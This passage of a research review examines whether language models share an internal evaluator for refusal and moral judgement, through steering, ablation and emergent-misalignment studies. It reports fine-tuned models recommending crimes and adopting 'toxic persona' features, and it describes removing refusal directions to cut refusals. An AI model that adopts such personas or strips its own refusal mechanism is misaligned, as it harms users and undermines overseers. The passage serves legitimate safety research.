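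The gap also depends on the layer. It was 0.42 at layer 16, the layer used in the table, but 0.10 at layer 12, where refusal transfer was 0.43 and judgement transfer was 0.53. If refusal and judgement used very different information throughout the network, we would expect a larger gap at layer 12. The two processes may separate between these layers, or the moral directions at layer 12 may capture different things.

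Another difficulty is that the moral directions come from comparing moral texts with neutral ones, and the moral texts include both kind and greedy acts. An average built this way may track whether a text raises a moral issue more than whether the act is right or wrong. An evaluative representation would have to distinguish good from bad. The larger set of 16 directions may do so, since good and bad acts could differ from neutral ones in opposite ways, but the published measurements don't isolate that distinction.

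OLMo is also a poor model for studying this kind of refusal. When requests were graded by how harmful the user's intention was, it refused only about 17 percent of the most severe ones. Its refusal rate at each of the five levels was either 0 or 17 percent, so each level may have had only six requests. It refused 62 percent of a different set of harmful requests, so it does have a working refusal mechanism, but many of the swaps may have moved a refusal signal too weak to affect the reply.

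All of this work comes from one author, Reblitz-Richardson, and neither paper seems to have been peer reviewed. Reblitz-Richardson published the main analysis plans before running the experiments and released the data behind the intervals, which makes the results easier to check, but leaves replication by other researchers to future work.

### Removing one output's direction and measuring the other

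A second experiment on OLMo removed directions instead of swapping content, and tested the model's replies. Removing the judgement direction at layer 16 raised the number of refusals from 62 to 74 out of 100. All 12 replies that changed went from an answer to a refusal, and removing random directions changed no replies. The judgement direction therefore has some influence on refusal, which we wouldn't expect if the two processes were fully separate.

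The judgement direction's influence on refusal is hard to interpret because removing the refusal direction at the same layer also raised the number of refusals to 78. This removal turned 33 answers into refusals and 17 refusals into answers. If removing the refusal direction can cause refusals, removing the judgement direction could cause them for reasons unrelated to judgement. In the opposite test, which checked whether the refusal direction influences judgement, removing it had no measurable effect on the accuracy of OLMo's moral judgements.

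The result was different in Llama. When Reblitz-Richardson removed the model's refusal direction by editing its weights, the share of harmful requests it refused fell from 90 to 47.5 percent. Its accuracy on 48 moral questions also fell, from 75 to 60 percent (36 correct answers to 29). Removing random directions of the same size had almost no effect. At half strength, the edit lowered accuracy by 8 points but left the refusal rate at 90 percent.

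This is evidence that refusal and moral judgement share something in Llama, but a difference of seven questions is small. Averaging may also have mixed moral information into the refusal direction. Repeating the test with an optimised direction, like those Wollschläger and colleagues found, would show whether refusal itself depends on what was lost.

### Differences between models

The interchange results for Llama also support shared content. Llama's refusal seems to be fixed before layer 16, so the fairest comparison with OLMo is at layer 12.

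| Model and layer | Refusal transfer | Judgement transfer | Refusal transfer: harm direction alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, layer 16 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| OLMo 3 7B, layer 12 | 0.43 | 0.53 | Not given |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 12 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, layer 14 | 0.54 | About 0.66 | 0.38 |

In Llama, swapping the moral directions reproduces most of the effect on both refusal and moral judgement, while swapping the harm direction alone reproduces noticeably less. Refusal in Llama therefore apparently depends on much more moral content than the harm direction carries, as expected if the two outputs share an evaluator. At layer 12, however, the two models differ more in how much of the refusal effect transfers than in the size of the gap between refusal and judgement.

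Qwen2.5's refusals seem to depend on more than the harm direction, but the result is unresolved. The gap between refusal and judgement was 0.12, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.25, which includes zero, and the test used only 19 pairs.

For GPT-OSS-20B there are only correlations and no interchange result, so the evidence doesn't show that harm causes this model's refusals. During the model's written reasoning, its refusal direction had a cosine of 0.49 with the harm direction and 0.13 with the moral content that remained once harm was removed. At the end of the request the cosine with harm was 0.98, but the two directions came from overlapping sets of prompts there, so they were almost certain to be similar.

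The moral directions that drove Llama's refusals overlapped by 0.21 with a set of harm directions and by 0.24 with directions for positive and negative sentiment. Random directions overlapped by less than 0.002. Llama's refusals may therefore depend on something more general than harm, such as whether a situation is good or bad in any respect. Several groups have looked for representations of that kind without studying refusal directly.

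### Moral, grammatical and economic value

A model's representations of different moral concerns seem to have something in common. Moral foundations theory, from psychology, sorts these concerns into a few types, such as care, loyalty and authority. In the OLMo family, *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (by the same author) found an average cosine of 0.26 between the directions for different types, compared with 0.013 between directions for unrelated non-moral concepts built in exactly the same way. A shared comparison set therefore can't explain the similarity between the moral types, although it could explain the similarity between the harm categories in Qwen2.

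There is no comparison set to correct for, so a cosine of 0.26 suggests that the common part makes up about 26 percent of each direction's squared length and that most of each direction is specific to one type. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) emphasises that separation more, and reports that models learn it during pretraining in a pattern that resembles human judgements.

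Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, tested whether moral value also affects a model's judgements unrelated to morality. They wrote 17 sentences about actions ranging from donating a kidney to selling fake cancer medicine, and made four versions of each with more and more grammatical errors. In another set, the sentences were all grammatical but mentioned an irrelevant background object, such as a watch or a clock, with a price from low to high. Human ratings of morality and grammar were almost uncorrelated (0.05), so a model that keeps the two apart should show almost no correlation either.

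Many models failed this test. For example, when rating grammar on a scale from −10 to 10, Qwen2.5 7B gave −3.8 to a grammatical sentence about abandoning one's children and 9.3 to an equally grammatical one about funding clean water.

| Model | Grammar ratings: correlation with human grammar ratings | Grammar ratings: correlation with human moral ratings | Economic ratings: correlation with price | Economic ratings: correlation with human moral ratings |
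|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.46 |

The grammar results are more convincing than the economic ones. A model asked for the economic value of a sentence about a kidney donor and a watch might reasonably count the donation as well as the watch, and there were no human economic ratings to show how people understood the question. Unusual wording probably doesn't explain the grammar results, because in Qwen2.5 7B the correlation remained at 0.40 when the researchers matched the sentences for how predictable they were to the model.

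Morality affects the models' ratings of grammar and economic value, but grammar and economic value barely affect their ratings of morality. If all three ratings came from a single measure of goodness, bad grammar should also have lowered the moral rating of a kind act. A better explanation is that the models have a fairly distinct representation of moral value, which partly influences their other judgements.

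To test this, Cho and colleagues intervened on a moral direction while the models gave their ratings. Removing the direction had no reliable effect, so they reversed it. At the best layer in Qwen2.5 7B, reversing the direction raised the correlation between economic ratings and price from 0.20 to 0.55. It also improved grammar ratings but did not affect ratings of animal sizes and other unrelated properties.

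The improvement suggests that the direction carries only part of the moral influence. Suppose an economic rating is the price plus an unwanted moral term m. If all of m came through this direction, reversing it would give the price minus m, which is just as distorted. If only half of m came through it, the reversed half would cancel the other half, leaving only the price. Reversing the direction also lowered the correlation between the model's moral ratings and human ones only from 0.92 to 0.68, so most of the moral information must reach the ratings another way.

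Information about moral value reaches outputs that have nothing to do with refusal, which supports one part of the shared evaluator hypothesis. Whether refusal uses the same information remains open. The base versions of three models showed the same internal overlap, so the overlap doesn't depend on refusal training.

### One axis for "good" and "true"

Lu, Song and Wang (2025) make a much broader claim in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*. They asked Qwen2.5 14B whether it supported or opposed statements on subjects such as abortion, and recorded its activations at the last token before the answer. The direction along which those activations varied most predicted the model's choice. Steering along this direction changed whether the model classified news headlines as positive or negative, and which word it chose from pairs such as "correct" and "incorrect".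 Steering did not affect its choice between "apple" and "banana".

The researchers then found a separate axis for words with pleasant and unpleasant meanings, and another for whether statements about alphabetical order are true. Positions on the word axis had a correlation of 0.964 with positions on the original axis, and positions on the alphabetical-order axis had a correlation of 0.995. The researchers concluded that models use one scale to evaluate both what is good and what is true, and they reported similar effects in eight models.

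Projections onto two perpendicular axes can be perfectly correlated. Suppose true statements are at (1, 1) and false ones at (−1, −1). The first coordinate predicts the second exactly, even though later layers might use only one of the axes. When the examples fall into two clear groups, a correlation of 0.995 may show little more than that both axes separate the groups.

The axis was measured just before the model answered, which also allows a simpler explanation. A model about to say "support", "positive" or "right" may have one signal for answering favourably. Separate assessments of value, sentiment and truth could all feed that signal, just as separate detectors could feed one refusal signal. The researchers used different letters for the answers in different tasks, so the axis can't just represent a particular word, but it could still represent agreement.

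Lu and colleagues also found that steering changes the reasons a model gives. When they steered the model towards endorsing a false claim about alphabetical order, it sometimes wrote that "i" comes before "h" to justify its answer. This is another reason to doubt the explanations Gemma gave for refusing to discuss hugs.

### A preference vector that also affects refusal

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, avoided some of these problems by recording activations at the end of each task description, where the model had no question to answer. They offered Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000 and let the models choose which to complete. From these choices they calculated how strongly each model preferred each task. They trained a probe to predict this preference from the activations and called the resulting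 direction the preference vector.

On new tasks, the predictions correlated with Gemma's preferences at 0.87 and with Qwen's at 0.94. They remained accurate (0.83 and 0.87) on topics left out of the training data. A shared evaluator should pass this kind of held-out test, although this one used preferences instead of harms. The vector also separated true statements from false ones, even though it was trained only on tasks.

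Steering showed that the vector affects Gemma's choices. Gilg and colleagues added it to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from the tokens of the other. The probability that Gemma chose the first task ranged from about 0.01 to 0.99 depending on the sign, while random directions had no effect. The same happened when both tasks were harmless, so the vector does more than turn refusal on and off. The researchers chose the range of steering strengths after looking at the results, but an effect this large is unlikely to depend on that choice.

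The paper also reports that steering along the vector changed whether the model refused harmful requests and whether it raised ethical concerns about long documents. A single vector therefore predicts preferences across many subjects and influences at least three kinds of behaviour. This is the strongest evidence so far that a language model can have something like a shared evaluator.

The vector seems to represent how favourable a task is to the character that the model is playing, rather than how harmful it is. For the usual assistant, harm would be one of several things that make a task unfavourable. Under Gemma's usual persona, harmful tasks scored 4.5 points lower on the vector than harmless tasks on the same topics. When the prompt told Gemma to play an evil character, the harmful tasks scored 1.2 points higher. A second probe, trained on a model that only encodes the text, still scored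 the harmful tasks lower, so the reversal probably doesn't come from the wording alone.

Emotional associations may also influence a model's preferences. In 2026, Anthropic found that directions for emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted which of 64 activities the model preferred. The activities ranged from being trusted with something important to helping defraud elderly people. Steering with positive emotions while the model read an option strengthened its preference for that option. Several distinct representations can therefore influence preference, though they might do so through a shared component.

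The preference vector could still be a readout of willingness to do a task, which separate detectors for harm, boredom and difficulty might each lower. Refusal would then change with the vector because an unwilling model refuses. The concerns about long documents fit this explanation less well, but a general reluctance to continue could also produce them.

Researchers could use the evil persona to separate preference from moral judgement. They could ask Gemma, in that role, whether the harmful task it favours would hurt anyone. If it answers correctly while the task scores high on the vector, its knowledge of harm must come from somewhere other than the vector. They could then steer along the vector and ask again. A change in the answer would suggest that preference and moral judgement share a state, if the answer uses neutral labels.

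## Narrow fine-tuning that changes conduct in unrelated domains

Steering and interchange experiments depend on which direction the researcher picks. Training a model on one kind of harm and then testing its conduct in unrelated domains avoids that choice. If a separate detector handled each kind of harm, we would expect changing one to leave the others unchanged.

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned chat models on 6,000 coding requests paired with insecure code. Afterwards the models sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. The rate of such answers depends heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives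 a rate of 20 percent on eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected and 6 percent on 48 that they had fixed in advance.

Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the user had requested for a security course. Because the code in the educational control is nearly identical to the original insecure code, the effect seems to depend on what the code implies about the assistant who wrote it. But the educational framing doesn't prevent the effect in every model. When Nadaf trained Qwen2.5 14B on each dataset, the model gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 percent of the time after training on the original insecure code and 4.5 to 8 percent after training on the educational version.

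In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI extended the result by training GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight other domains, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of wrong answers caused broad misalignment, while the matching sets of correct answers did not. When asked for ways to make money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme.

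A version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training gave similar results. The spread to unrelated domains therefore doesn't require the refusal mechanism that safety training builds, and whatever the domains share is probably something else.

### Why the general change is easier to learn

In the toy networks, a training step on poison requests also moved the defamation reading in network A but not in network B. A shared component also means that a narrow change requires a larger change to the readout's weights. Suppose network A writes 3u + eᵢ, so a poison request is at (3, 1, 0, 0) and a defamation request at (3, 0, 1, 0). We want to raise the poison reading by 1 with the smallest possible change to the readout's weights.

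| Change to the readout's weights | Size of the change | Effect on poison reading | Effect on defamation reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.1, 0, 0) | 0.32 | +1 | +0.9 |
| (0.11, 0.68, −0.32, −0.32) | 0.82 | +1 | 0 |

The second row shows the smallest narrow change, meaning one that does not affect the other two categories. It is about 2.6 times as large as the general change. In network B, the smallest change of any kind is narrow.

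Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference in real models in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*. Puri and Prakash (2026) report in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* that a model can learn to give bad advice in only one domain if training also penalises it for drifting from its original outputs. But the general solution fits the training data better for the same size of weight change, and it holds up better when researchers disturb the weights.

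Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a narrow solution without such a penalty by varying the learning-rate schedule while training Qwen2.5 32B on risky financial advice. They found no run that fit the data equally well and was meaningfully better aligned in other domains. Varying the schedule is a fairly weak way to search, so this mostly shows that training doesn't easily reach the narrow solution.

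These results count against a patchwork of fully separate detectors, because the easiest change for training to make there would have been a narrow one. But they don't show that the model has a single evaluator, because the effects of training would also spread if many detectors fed a shared output. The shared state could be an assessment of harm, but it could also be a habit of answering carelessly or a representation of who is speaking.

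Some of the spread may also come from ordinary damage to earlier safety training. Zhang and colleagues trained models on chemistry answers from a public forum, and even the most upvoted answers caused some broad misalignment, though less than the most downvoted ones.

*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* reports a pruning experiment that damage of that kind can't easily explain. Before fine-tuning, the researchers deleted a small set of weights they had linked to misalignment from one domain, such as bad medical advice. The model could still learn to give bad advice in the training domain, but misalignment elsewhere fell. In most cases, the deletion also reduced this broader misalignment when they fine-tuned the model on a different domain. Deleting the weights behind harmful answers to harmful requests did not reduce it, so the part shared across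 domains is not simply the mechanism for writing harmful text.

### Three explanations

There are at least three candidates for what the domains share.

| What training changes | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| The sign or weight of a shared evaluation | Conduct gets worse wherever the evaluation matters. If the sign changed, the model also calls harmful acts good. If only the weight changed, its judgements stay correct. |
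| The character, or persona, that the model adopts | The character's other traits appear too, including some unrelated to harm. The model can still tell which acts are harmful. |
| The style of its output | The spread follows the tone, length and format of the training data, and shrinks if these change while the content stays the same. |

### A shared direction that depends on format

In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) computed a direction by subtracting a fine-tuned model's average activation on aligned answers from its average on misaligned ones. According to Wang and colleagues, adding this direction to the original model made it misaligned, and removing it from many different misaligned models made them better aligned. Directions from models trained on different datasets mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8.

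A shared state predicts this kind of transfer. However, the best-known training sets in this line of work, on medicine, finance and extreme sports, all consist of a user asking for advice and an assistant giving bad advice. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares directions from models trained on a wider range of data.

| Model | Training sets compared | Average cosine similarity |
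|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | Bad medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Bad medical advice and the same advice rewritten as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes rewritten as code | −0.12 |

The two results for unpopular tastes are hard to reconcile with a shared evaluation of harm. In one example from that dataset, the assistant admits to liking out-of-tune recorder solos, which is harmless, yet the direction from the dataset closely matches the one from dangerous medical advice. The match disappears when the same tastes appear inside a Python function.

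The OLMo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5 percent of the time. Removing its own direction lowered this rate to 1.3 percent, but removing the direction taken from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.3 percent. If both directions measured the same evaluation, removing either one should have lowered the rate.

With the content held constant, training on code produced on average about half as much misalignment as training on advice. This partly supports the explanation based on output style, but a good deal of misalignment remained. The low cosines for code are hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues note that models trained on insecure code tend to answer ordinary questions with code, so a direction from such a model may partly represent writing code.

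Response length can also make it look as if a few good examples have restored a model's old persona or evaluation. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that insecure code had misaligned and trained it for 35 steps on good answers. Its misalignment fell from about 15 percent to 0.1 percent with secure code and to 0.5 percent with correct health advice. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a similarly quick recovery in its own models was largely an effect of response length. After the researchers equalised the lengths, they could repeatedly switch the models between alignment and misalignment.

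### Features for villains and sarcasm

Wang and colleagues looked for what had changed inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, which they had trained on activations from pretraining text. They selected the 1,000 features whose activity rose most after training on wrong answers, steered the model with each, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment best.

The strongest of the ten features was active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on prompts that tell a model to play an unrestricted character. Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o caused misalignment, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models reduced misalignment. Several of the other nine features concerned sarcasm or satire.

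Their explanation is that a model learns many characters from pretraining text, including villains, and that training on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it, along with those characters' other traits. After being rewarded for wrong answers, some of OpenAI's reasoning models referred to a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models, and steering with single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62 percent. When they searched a million web documents for text that activated these features, they found stories about villains and domination.

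The features had different effects. The toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts without making it less accurate, while a sarcasm feature caused factual errors. Different training sets also activated different mixtures of features and led to different kinds of bad behaviour. A single evaluation with its sign reversed would not obviously produce this variety. However, a sparse autoencoder can split one variable into many features. The researchers also chose these ten for their effect on misalignment, so they may have missed other changes that matter less for steering.

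Nadaf looked for a persona representation in Qwen2.5 14B before any harmful fine-tuning. The same response was run through the model twice, once with a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with a prompt describing the speaker as cautious. Because the words were identical, the difference in activations should reflect the speaker. These differences defined a four-dimensional subspace for each of four domains, and the subspaces overlapped by 0.51 on average, compared with less than 0.001 for random ones. A subspace built from differences in writing style overlapped with the persona subspace by only 0.18, which counts against a purely stylistic explanation.

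| Intervention on Qwen2.5 14B | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on bad advice | 27.7% |
| Same, with the persona subspace removed throughout training | 0% |
| Same, with a random subspace removed throughout training | 27.5% |
| No fine-tuning, persona subspace added at the highest usable strength | 45.4% |

These effects are large and the control is suitable, but removing the subspace during training also stopped the model from learning to give bad advice in the training domain, so there may have been less bad behavior to spread to other domains. Removing the subspace after training eliminated only about a third of the misalignment.

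The subspace also may not represent a persona. Advice from a reckless speaker is more likely to be dangerous, so a model with a shared evaluator might assess the same words as more harmful after the "reckless" prompt. The difference in activations would then reflect that assessment as well as the speaker's character. All of these results come from one researcher and one model.

Li and colleagues reject the persona explanation because the misalignment is uneven. They measured how far each test prompt lay from the fine-tuning data in the original model's activations. The further a prompt was from that data, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. When they told four unmodified models to act evil, the average correlation was only −0.08, though it ranged from −0.66 to 0.69.

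This is good evidence against a complete and permanent switch to an evil character, but weaker evidence against a character the model adopts only some of the time. An instruction to act evil is present in every conversation, whereas fine-tuning may have taught the model to adopt the character mainly in situations that resemble its training. Fine-tuning could reweight a shared evaluation in the same uneven way.

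### Whether the evaluation changed sign

In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) asked three sizes of GPT-4.1 to rate themselves on scales such as good to evil, from 0 (aligned) to 1 (misaligned). The original models rated themselves close to 0. The average rose to 0.62 in models fine-tuned on wrong trivia answers and 0.36 in those fine-tuned on insecure code. If fine-tuning had reversed the models' sense of good and bad, they should have considered their new conduct good.

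The models therefore seem to apply words like "harmful" to themselves fairly accurately, which suggests that their knowledge of harm survived. That fits a change in persona or in the evaluation's weight better than a change in the evaluation's sign. But a model that has learned to answer trivia questions wrongly might also answer questions about itself wrongly, and call itself "harmful" because it would once have said "harmless". This is less of a problem for the code models, and their ratings rose less.

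The clearest reversal comes from *reward models*, which score answers so that developers can train chat models to prefer the better ones. Puri and Prakash fine-tuned two of them on 1,000 pairs of answers from a single domain, labelling the harmful answer in each pair as better. The original models almost never preferred the harmful answer. After training on medical advice, the Llama-based model preferred the harmful answer in 86 percent of pairs from seven other domains, including law and home safety. After training on financial advice, it did so in 97 percent. A control model that learned to prefer the politer of two sound medical answers chose harmful advice in 9.5 percent of pairs.

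Training barely changed the weights that convert the final activation into a score. It changed the activations themselves, so the reversal happened before the final readout. Training on politeness shrank the average gap between the scores of sound and harmful advice from about 37 points to 3, but sound advice still scored higher on average. Training on harmful preferences shrank the gap so much that a small further shift reversed it.

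This looks like a shared evaluation of limited scope changing sign. On a standard safety test, the altered models lost 7 to 11 points of accuracy and still usually preferred the safe answer. If training had reversed a general evaluation of harm, they should have failed most of that test. The domains that did reverse all involved plausible but bad advice, so the shared evaluation may concern the quality of advice. Unlike a chat model, a reward model also has to put every domain on one scale. When Puri and Prakash trained the underlying chat models on the same pairs, preferences shifted much less.

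A persona and a shared evaluation could also work together. The preference vector that Gilg and colleagues found, for example, favoured harmful tasks only when Gemma played an evil character. If fine-tuning makes such a character more likely, the model's preferences could reverse without any change in its knowledge of what is harmful. The villain features, the model's ratings of itself as harmful and its bad advice in unrelated domains would then all have one cause.
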